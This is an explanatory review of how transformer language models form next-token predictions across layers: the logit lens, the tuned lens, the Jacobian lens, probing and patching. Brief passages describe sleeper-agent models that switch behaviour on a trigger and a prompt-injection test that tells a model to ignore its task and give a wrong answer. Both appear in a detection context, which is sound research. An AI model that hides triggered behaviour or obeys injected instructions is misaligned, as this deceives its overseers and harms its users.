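# Intermediate-layer predictions in transformer language models, and decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa)

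## How a transformer arrives at a next-word prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and makes its prediction after the last one. The numbers a middle layer produces usually have the same format as those the last layer produces, so researchers can also convert them into a provisional next-word prediction, or *layer prediction*. Researchers use layer predictions to study how an answer forms, and some also use them to change the answer. For example, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that subtracts an early layer's prediction from the final one to try to make the output more factual.

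### From text to hidden states

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a paper on where models store facts, uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model in the paper gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, but "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", so this prompt has nine tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a learned table. Each layer updates the vector at every position. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a LLaMA-architecture model with 32 layers, in which each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

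Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what each head computes. For a given position, the head multiplies hidden states by learned matrices to get a query vector for that position and a key vector for that position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives a score for each position, and the head converts these scores into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of the hidden states at those positions, multiplied by another learned matrix. In the example, a head at "of" might put most of its weight on "le" and so bring over information about the Space Needle. Information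 never moves from later positions to earlier ones, so only the last position, "of", has access to all nine tokens, and the model makes its prediction there.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it (typically by a factor of four), applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In one common interpretation, the first matrix acts as a set of pattern detectors and the second stores a vector for each detector, and the block adds up these vectors in proportion to how strongly each detector fires. Interpretability researchers often attribute the recall of facts to these blocks.

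Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. If h₀ is the embedding at some position, and aₖ and fₖ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer k, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (aₗ + fₗ)

This running sum is called the *residual stream*, a name from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of a component already present. A hidden state from a middle layer can therefore contain components that are missing from the final one.

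Some models from 2026 do not use a plain sum of layer outputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain in *GHC* (2026) that adding every output with a weight of one to a fixed-width vector can dilute the contribution of later layers and make early information hard to retrieve. One remedy, hyper-connections, keeps several parallel residual streams and mixes them with learned weights. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a constrained version of this. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) instead uses attention residuals, a weighted sum of earlier outputs whose weights the model computes for each token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. The LLaMA models on which Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa use a single stream and a plain sum.

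### From the last hidden state to a word

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the final position. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift; Llama 2 and many others use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. The model then multiplies the result by the *unembedding*, a matrix that yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

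probabilities = softmax(unembedding × normalisation(last hidden state))

The *softmax* turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Seattle", "Toronto" and "Paris", with logits 2.77, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 16, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

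A rule then picks a token using these probabilities. *Failure by Interference* (2025) names the two usual rules. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, here "Seattle". *Sampling* draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in a hundred runs it would produce "Toronto" about fifteen times. The chosen token goes at the end of the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. Because the rule is not part of the trained network, engineers can change it, or the probabilities it uses, without retraining, as DoLa does.

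### Decoding a hidden state before the last layer

The unembedding accepts any vector of the right width, and in a standard transformer every hidden state has that width. It would accept a random vector as well, of course. The reason to expect something sensible from a middle layer lies in the sum. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final logits as a function of the hidden state at any layer ℓ:

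final logits = unembedding × normalisation(hₗ + everything the later layers add)

Decoding hₗ by itself amounts to setting the later additions to zero. Researchers call this direct reading the logit lens.

Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose the hidden state after layer 20 decodes to probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If one ignores the normalisation, the later layers have made up the whole difference between those figures and the final ones:

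| Token | Logit at layer 20 | Probability at layer 20 | Added by later layers | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.47 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 2.77 | 0.80 |
| Toronto | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Paris | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The columns add up because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding the results. Ferrando and colleagues use this property to calculate how much each head and feed-forward block contributes to a token's logit. The normalisation complicates this calculation somewhat because it rescales by the spread of the complete sum, which differs from layer to layer.

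*Early exit* means stopping at an intermediate layer and using its prediction as the output, which saves computing the remaining layers. A layer prediction is calculated the same way, but the model may still run the remaining layers. According to Chuang and colleagues, early exit works even in models not specially trained for it, because residual connections make hidden states evolve gradually.

Decoding at the bottom of the stack reveals little about the next word. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model uses only one token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow it, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Decoding the prompt's last position at layer 0 could therefore give, at best, words that are common after "of", regardless of the Space Needle earlier in the prompt. In some models, it may instead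 return "of" itself. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two openly available models, the logit lens often ranked the input token first.

Belrose and colleagues designed their methods mainly for transformers that normalise the input of each block but not the running sum itself. They say this layout is far more common among leading models than the older one, which normalises the sum after each addition.

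An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that the additive form guarantees nothing. Each later layer's output is a nonlinear function of the hidden state it receives, so any change at layer 20 also changes every later term in the sum. The note adds that a network without residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on the others. The case for the logit lens must therefore rest on experimental results. This objection seems right, but it is compatible with the gradual change that Chuang and colleagues describe, because their claim is about how trained models behave. The note also suggests that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that exploit the additive flow.

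### Measuring predictions and the distance between them

Three quantities recur in studies of layer predictions. In the example, the final distribution is P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the prediction at layer 20 is Q = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

*Entropy* measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For P, the three terms are about 0.26, 0.41 and 0.22, and their sum before rounding is about 0.88 bits. For Q, the entropy is 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three equally likely tokens. The model has therefore become more confident between layer 20 and the top. The entropy would have been the same if the model had become just as confident about "Paris" instead.

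The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far Q is from P, with each token weighted by its probability under P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Here "Seattle" contributes 0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.40) = 0.80, "Toronto" −0.18 and "Paris" −0.12, for a total of 0.50 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.61 bits, so the order matters. KL divergence also has no upper bound, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under P.

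The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) removes both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The two KL terms are 0.142 and 0.120 bits, so the JSD, which is their average, is 0.13 bits. JSD is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. DoLa uses JSD to choose the layer whose prediction it subtracts.

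### Information present in a state and information the model uses

A layer prediction extracts only information about the next token. To test whether a hidden state contains other information, such as a sentence's sentiment, researchers often train a *linear probe*. They run the model on many labelled examples, save the hidden states from one layer, and fit a simple classifier that multiplies each state by a weight matrix and adds a constant. If the classifier labels new examples correctly, the property is linearly decodable at that layer. However, a classifier can also succeed because it has enough parameters to fit arbitrary labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore recommends training a second probe on random labels and reporting how much better the original probe performs.

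*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state, or the output of one block, with its counterpart from another run and records how the prediction changes. In the Space Needle example, adding noise to the four tokens of "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenters then copied clean feed-forward outputs back into the corrupted run, ten adjacent layers at a time, to see which restored the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) measures this kind of recovery as the patched score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score. On the probabilities above, a patch that brought "Seattle" back to 0.462 would score one half. One can also patch corrupted values into a clean run to find what breaks the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and calls patching clean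 values into a corrupted run denoising. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations. Ferrando and colleagues point out that later components sometimes compensate for a patched one, which hides its role.

A probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but the model may not use it, because a state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. Patching can show that the model does use it. For some purposes, such as monitoring, it is enough that the information is present, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a mention of the year 2024, appears in the prompt. A single linear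 direction in the hidden states separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance).

Claims about how a model reaches its answer need more. *Amnesic probing* tests use by deletion: it takes the direction w that a probe has found, subtracts from the hidden state h its component along w,

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the model's performance drops. A clear drop suggests that the model relied on the information, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. No drop proves little, since the same information may exist elsewhere in redundant form.

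Layer predictions, like probes, show what information can be recovered from a hidden state. If "Seattle" ranks first when we decode the hidden state after layer 20, we still need an intervention such as patching to find out whether the final answer depends on that information.

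## Reading the middle layers: the logit lens and the tuned lens

### The first readings, on GPT-2

The logit lens got its name from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post looks at GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and mostly at its largest version, with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Written out for the hidden state after layer ℓ, the method is:

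layer prediction at ℓ = softmax(unembedding × normalisation(hₗ))

Nostalgebraist ran the model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and arranged the results in a grid, with one column per text position and one row for every second layer. Each cell showed the top-ranked token. The tokens in the lowest rows were sometimes nonsense. Higher rows showed words of the right part of speech or register, and then plausible continuations. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers gave "oreceptor" and later ones gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an earlier layer gave "million" and later ones gave a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion".

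The post also tracked the rank of the final layer's top token at each layer, since a layer's top token alone leaves out most of its distribution. At most positions, the final layer's top token was already ranked near the top by the middle layers, and the remaining layers mainly reordered a short list of candidates. The KL divergence between the final distribution and each layer's prediction also shrank smoothly with depth, except for one very large drop at the first layer.

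The input token's disappearance from the top of the list after one layer puzzled nostalgebraist. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and decode tokens, so decoding an embedding gives back almost exactly the input token, and one might expect later layers to shift gradually from the input toward the output. The model could still copy the input token later. In a prompt that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the last few layers.

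Readers' comments resolved part of the puzzle. KL divergence is not a distance, so a large drop in divergence from the output does not mean an equally large move away from the input. When nostalgebraist plotted the divergence from the input, the first jump was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, and the first "plasma" stayed unusually high. Perhaps early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. However, "G" and "PT" faded quickly even at their first appearance in the text, which does not fit this explanation.

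The post also explains why the logit lens could have failed. A network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its hidden states at every layer. The lens would then return gibberish, even though no information had been lost. Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why training tends to avoid this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the state as it is, and weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours many small changes over one large one. If the penalty grows with the square of the change, a change of size 1 in one layer adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. Some models depart from these tendencies.

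### How a single update promotes a token

The logit lens shows that a prediction changed between two layers, but not what changed it. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined the feed-forward blocks of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Each block had 4,096 pattern detectors, each with its own stored *value vector*. The researchers decoded these vectors with the unembedding, as the logit lens decodes hidden states, and compared each vector's top token with the word that followed the training passage that most strongly activated its detector.

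In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some individual vectors did much better. One detector in layer 15 fired on passages such as "owing in large", and its value vector ranked "part" first. "Part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated the detector most strongly. Still, a single vector usually doesn't determine what a layer adds. Hundreds of detectors fired at once in each layer, and in at least 68% of examples the block's complete output had a different top token from every value vector in it.

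Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one such vector does to the probabilities. If detector i fires with strength mᵢ and has value vector vᵢ, and if e_w is the row of the unembedding for token w, then adding mᵢvᵢ raises the logit of w by

mᵢ (e_w · vᵢ)

when one ignores the normalisation. The softmax turns this addition into a multiplication: before rescaling, the probability of w grows by a factor of e to that power. Take the invented layer-20 prediction from the previous section, with "Seattle" at 0.40, "Toronto" at 0.35 and "Paris" at 0.25. A value vector that adds 0.7 to the logit of "Seattle" and nothing to the others doubles the weight of "Seattle". After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18.

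Many value vectors promote a recognisable group of words. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". Graduate students inspected the top 30 tokens of sampled vectors and could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55% in the Wikipedia model. They could also assign 16% and 23% for random vectors with similar statistics, so people see some patterns even in noise. A block's complete output was harder to interpret than individual value vectors. The students could assign only 12% of its top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, excluding function words and punctuation.

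A token can reach first place because updates raise its logit or because they lower the logits of other tokens. To distinguish these, the researchers took the ten largest contributions in each layer and recorded how much each added to a token's logit. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these contributions added 1.3 on average to tokens that rose to first place and stayed there, and the most favourable one added 8.5. They added only about 0.1 on average to tokens that lost first place, so those tokens were mostly overtaken rather than pushed down. In the Wikipedia model, the averages were near zero for both groups. Only the most favourable contribution differed, at 1.2 for tokens that rose and 0.5 for tokens that lost first place, so the evidence that tokens rise by being pushed up is weaker for that model. In the last few layers of both models, some large contributions instead pushed the leading token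 down.

The researchers also picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 that promoted harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their strengths at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. When they used an automatic toxicity rater to choose the vectors instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. Decoding the vectors therefore gave usable information about their effect, at least when a person chose them.

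### Where the logit lens breaks down

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and found that it extracted little of use. Running the model's last layer on the intermediate state before decoding helped only in part. Belrose and colleagues show an example in which GPT-Neo-2.7B is given the abstract of the original transformer paper, and the top tokens make no sense before layer 21. The lens also did poorly on BLOOM and on OPT 125M, where it often returned the input token.

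Even readable layer predictions can be systematically wrong. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, for the final layer and for each earlier layer. If an earlier layer gives "the" 20% on average and the final layer gives it 5%, the earlier layer is biased towards "the", whatever the prompt. They measured each layer's bias as the KL divergence between its averages and the final layer's. This bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final-layer averages of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

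This bias limits what one can infer from a *prediction trajectory*, the sequence of layer predictions from the first layer to the last. If the lens assigns "Seattle" too little probability at layer 10 on every prompt, a later rise in that probability may only reflect the bias shrinking. A trajectory with such a bias is therefore unlike a rational forecaster's changing belief, because an observer should not be able to predict in advance which way new evidence will move the forecaster's estimates.

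Belrose and colleagues identify several causes:

- **The later layers do not add zero on average.** The logit lens sets all later additions to zero. If those layers always add roughly the same vector, the final normalisation and unembedding expect it to be there, and a state without it looks unlike anything they normally receive.
- **A few entries of the hidden state vary enormously.** In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such entries, and they dominate the statistics of the layers above. Such entries are spread unevenly across layers, so they can distort some readings much more than others.
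- **The representation drifts.** The researchers compared which entries vary together at each layer. With the two extreme entries removed, the pattern changed gradually with depth, so that distant layers had less in common. In many models it also changed sharply at the final layer, the one whose format the unembedding expects.

The earlier work on value vectors fits this account. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers of their model might not use the same space as the output, which would explain why decoding below layer 11 revealed so little.

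Oskin (2026) argues in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that the mismatch is useful to the model. He trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2, decoded what each block adds, and measured its angle to the final logits. An addition at 90 degrees does nothing to favour the eventual answer. Attention outputs stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. Feed-forward outputs were near 85 degrees for most of the stack and fell to about 55 degrees at the end. On average, the final top token reached first place and stayed there from layer 9.2, but at 39% of positions this happened only in the last layer.

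Oskin's explanation starts from the fact that attention averages vectors from many positions. If those vectors held next-word predictions in a form the unembedding could decode, averaging would mix each position's prediction with its neighbours'. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention averages slightly towards the unembedding's directions. A 10-degree rotation raised the model's loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the ratio was only 1.05. This is good evidence that averaging causes the extra loss, at least for small rotations. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, because a random rotation that large also does serious harm. How late the answer appears probably depends on the model, however. Oskin's models had only 125 million parameters, and nostalgebraist's grids show the token a model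 finally predicts near the top much earlier in a model twelve times as large.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for these problems by training a small translation step for each layer. In place of zero, it adds a learned constant vector bₗ that stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. It also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix Aₗ, which converts the format of layer ℓ into the format of the last layer. Together these make an *affine map*, and the usual decoding follows:

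tuned lens at ℓ = softmax(unembedding × normalisation(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The model itself stays frozen. At the start of training Aₗ changes nothing and the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training then adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimise

KL(final distribution ‖ tuned-lens distribution)

averaged over a large amount of text. The target is the model's own output, whether or not it is correct. If the model wrongly favours "Toronto", the lens has to learn to favour "Toronto" as well. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that the lens would have no incentive to learn things about the text that the model itself had not learned, a common worry with probes trained on correct answers.

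Training takes little compute. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each matrix has about 17 million entries. Training a separate unembedding for each layer instead would require over 200 million entries per layer with GPT-2's vocabulary. The researchers found that this alternative trained more slowly and often gave worse predictions.

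"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compared the two lenses by *perplexity*, which measures how well a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is as good as choosing evenly among 20 tokens, and lower is better. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer tested. Its perplexity also varied less between models, and its bias was much smaller. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had lower perplexity whether or not the researchers used nostalgebraist's 2021 modification, which runs the model's last layer before decoding, so the translation step does something that the modification does not.

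A translation step trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, but it did worse the more the two layers' statistics differed (rank correlation −0.78). This supports the idea that drift was part of the original problem. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also did about as well on Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from that model, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, losing at most 0.3 bits per byte on general web text.

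However, a lens can achieve lower perplexity in the early layers just by favouring common words at every position, without finding an early version of the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the matrix Aₗ had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's whole advantage came from the constant bₗ, which is the same for every prompt.

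### Whether the lens uses the same directions as the model

A trained map could in principle pick up on features of a hidden state that the rest of the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a method they call *causal basis extraction*. It has four steps:

1. Take a direction in the hidden state and erase it, by replacing each state's component along that direction with its average over the data.
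2. Measure how far this moves the output of the tuned lens, as a KL divergence. Search for the direction with the largest effect.
3. Search for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and repeat to get a ranked list.
4. Erase each of these directions in the model's own hidden states, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the final output moves.

When directions were erased at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was more sensitive overall, since erasing any direction changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

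An influential direction could still push the lens and the model towards different tokens, so the researchers ran a second test. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced a state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from an unrelated text, then checked whether the lens and the final output moved towards the same tokens. Agreement increased with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

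These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on features with no effect on the output. However, some agreement was likely from the start, because the lens is trained to imitate the remaining layers. The tests also do not show that the model computes anything like the lens's distribution at layer 18, because the remaining layers might use the same directions to work out an answer that the model has not yet reached at that point.

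### How much of the hidden state a trajectory keeps

A prediction trajectory is much smaller than the hidden states behind it, but it is enough for some purposes, such as detecting prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. Belrose and colleagues added a line to multiple-choice prompts that told Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They fitted a standard outlier detector only on trajectories from normal prompts, then tested how well it flagged the altered ones. Its AUROC rounded to 1.00 on five of nine tasks with the tuned lens, and ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 on the same five with the logit lens.

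But a simpler detector that used the hidden state of one middle layer also scored 1.00 on all five tasks. It did much better than the trajectories on a sixth task (1.00 against 0.74 at best) and worse on a seventh (0.57 against 0.81), so the trajectories had no general advantage for detection.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured the loss directly. The researchers, at Apple, showed images of simple objects to three models that accept both images and text, and asked questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. The model had to answer in one word. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the image from different stages of the computation. One set of probes received the hidden state. Another received only the tuned-lens logits of two tokens, in practice "yes" and "no", at each layer. Others received the highest logits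 from the final layer alone. For Qwen3-VL-8B the results were:

| What the probe received | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy) | Its size (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory of two tokens | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits, as many values as the trajectory | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
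| Final logits of two tokens | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |

The trajectory of just two tokens retained a good deal of information about the image, including details the question wasn't about, but clearly less than the hidden state. The final logits of the same two tokens retained almost nothing, so nearly all the extra information came from the earlier layers. More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that the probes recovered about as much from final-layer logits as from the trajectory when both had the same number of values (66 to 82, depending on the model). They recovered more about colour from the final-layer logits, although the colour was often named in the question.

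Information about the image therefore survives in tokens with no chance of being the answer. Looking only at the top token of each layer discards most of it. Fedzechkina and colleagues present this as a privacy risk, because many commercial services let users see the top 20 logits. Their probes still recovered many details from those 20 alone, though less accurately. The researchers do not claim that the model uses this information to answer.

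### What neither lens can establish

Both lenses read a hidden state without changing anything, so Barez and colleagues call the logit lens correlational. For the same reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly, pairs every lens reading with an intervention.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets people without a technical background decode a state and patch it into another prompt. In one example, decoding and patching gave different results. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at "Tower" decoded to "France" first and "Paris" only third. Patching this state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The state carried enough information to produce "Paris" in a prompt that required a city, even though "Paris" was not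 its top decoded token. Conversely, a token that ranks first in a middle layer may drop out before the final layer.

A lens can also miss an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe its content. The researchers used both methods to check whether the model had already settled on the correct answer at each of 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. In the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. In nearly all the rest, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not.

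A positive reading from the logit lens is therefore more trustworthy than a negative one. But the gap may overstate what the lens misses, because Patchscopes runs more of the model on the state and could finish an incomplete calculation. The same study found that a tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of these yes-or-no readings. That tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples, so training may have changed it very little.

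The token a layer appears to predict can also depend on the design of the lens, even when the lens is well trained. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of lens with the same number of parameters on the smallest GPT-2. The two lenses matched the model's output almost equally well, with average KL divergences of 0.539 and 0.543, but they put the same token first only 79% of the time. Agreement was usually lower in early layers, which are the hardest to decode with any lens.

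### Newer lenses

The lens that Pettyjohn and colleagues developed, OmniLens, makes the tuned lens cheap enough for large models. A full matrix Aₗ has d² entries for hidden states of width d. OmniLens replaces it with the identity plus a product of two thin matrices, B and A, which have only r columns and r rows respectively:

Aₗ = I + (α/r) BA

where α is a fixed scaling factor. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, this needs about 3% as many parameters. The lens also trains on a selection of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, which saves memory. On the smallest GPT-2 the average KL divergence rose from 0.543 to 0.600, a modest loss.

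These savings let the researchers train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, including lenses for the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. With this many lenses, they could compare where a behaviour was easiest to see with where changing the model had the most effect. These places often differed, so the layer where a lens shows a behaviour most clearly may not be the best place to change it.

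The *Jacobian lens*, from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, replaces the tuned lens's training target altogether. It asks how a small change in a hidden state would, on average, change the model's output now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. The researchers compute the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to the state at layer ℓ, and average it over positions and 1,000 text samples to get a matrix Jₗ. They then decode as usual:

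Jacobian lens at ℓ = softmax(unembedding × normalisation(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Averaging over many texts is meant to bring out words that the state generally disposes the model to output, even if it does not output them next.

One comparison used a question that required the model to identify the planet Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but in the lower half of the model it gave only fragments of words. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the model and never ranked "Mars" first. It is trained to predict the final answer, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

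The same pattern held on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on all six, though sometimes only slightly more than the logit lens, and the tuned lens recovered the fewest. On multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's directions for these concepts also changed the output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's directions. However, the tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution most closely, and through most of the model the Jacobian lens matched it less closely than the logit lens did.

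Independent results are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the paper's core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva, repeated its analysis with the plain logit lens and found that the Jacobian lens recovered more in the late middle layers. But *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data and several changes to the method did not alter the result. Those models are at least tens of times, and perhaps hundreds of times, smaller than the ones on which the method worked best, and they may hold fewer intermediate concepts.

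## Tracing four open models layer by layer

Most of the readings so far concern single prompts or single components. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) instead used large sets of prompts and counted which tokens the tuned lens ranks first at each layer. They studied four open models, GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with lenses released by the method's developers. They found a pattern they call "guess-then-refine", in which the lens ranks very common words first at early layers and words that fit the context first at later layers. The counts are clear, but it is less clear whether the early guesses come from the model or from the lens.

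### Common words in the early layers

The researchers ran each model's tokenizer over English Wikipedia and sorted the vocabulary into four buckets by frequency:

| Bucket | Share of all tokens in the text |
|---|---|
| 10 most common tokens | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All other tokens | 35–40% |

They then cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded each layer's top prediction for the next token. Typical prefixes were a sentence or longer, and the shortest were two words, such as "Several different".

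In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but about a third after the final layer. Tokens outside the thousand most common were the top prediction in about 10% of cases in the early layers and roughly four times as often in the final layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

To measure how provisional these predictions are, Gupta and colleagues define a *flip rate* for each layer and bucket:

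flip rate = predictions that differ from the model's final top token / all top predictions in that bucket

When Pythia's top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens, it changed in later layers about 80% of the time. For tokens outside the thousand most frequent, the rate was close to 100%. Predictions from deeper layers are less likely to change.

The 20% that survive suggest that the first layer holds some information about the next token. "The" makes up only 4–5% of Wikipedia tokens, so a lens that output "the" at every position would probably match the final prediction less than 20% of the time. The information most likely comes from the current token, since words like "in" and "of" often precede "the". *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports consistent figures for a 12-layer model, where the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first 3.5% of the time at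 the embedding, 9.0% after the first layer, 12.6% after the fifth and 39.0% at the end. After the first layer, the lens already predicted "Lincoln" from "Abraham".

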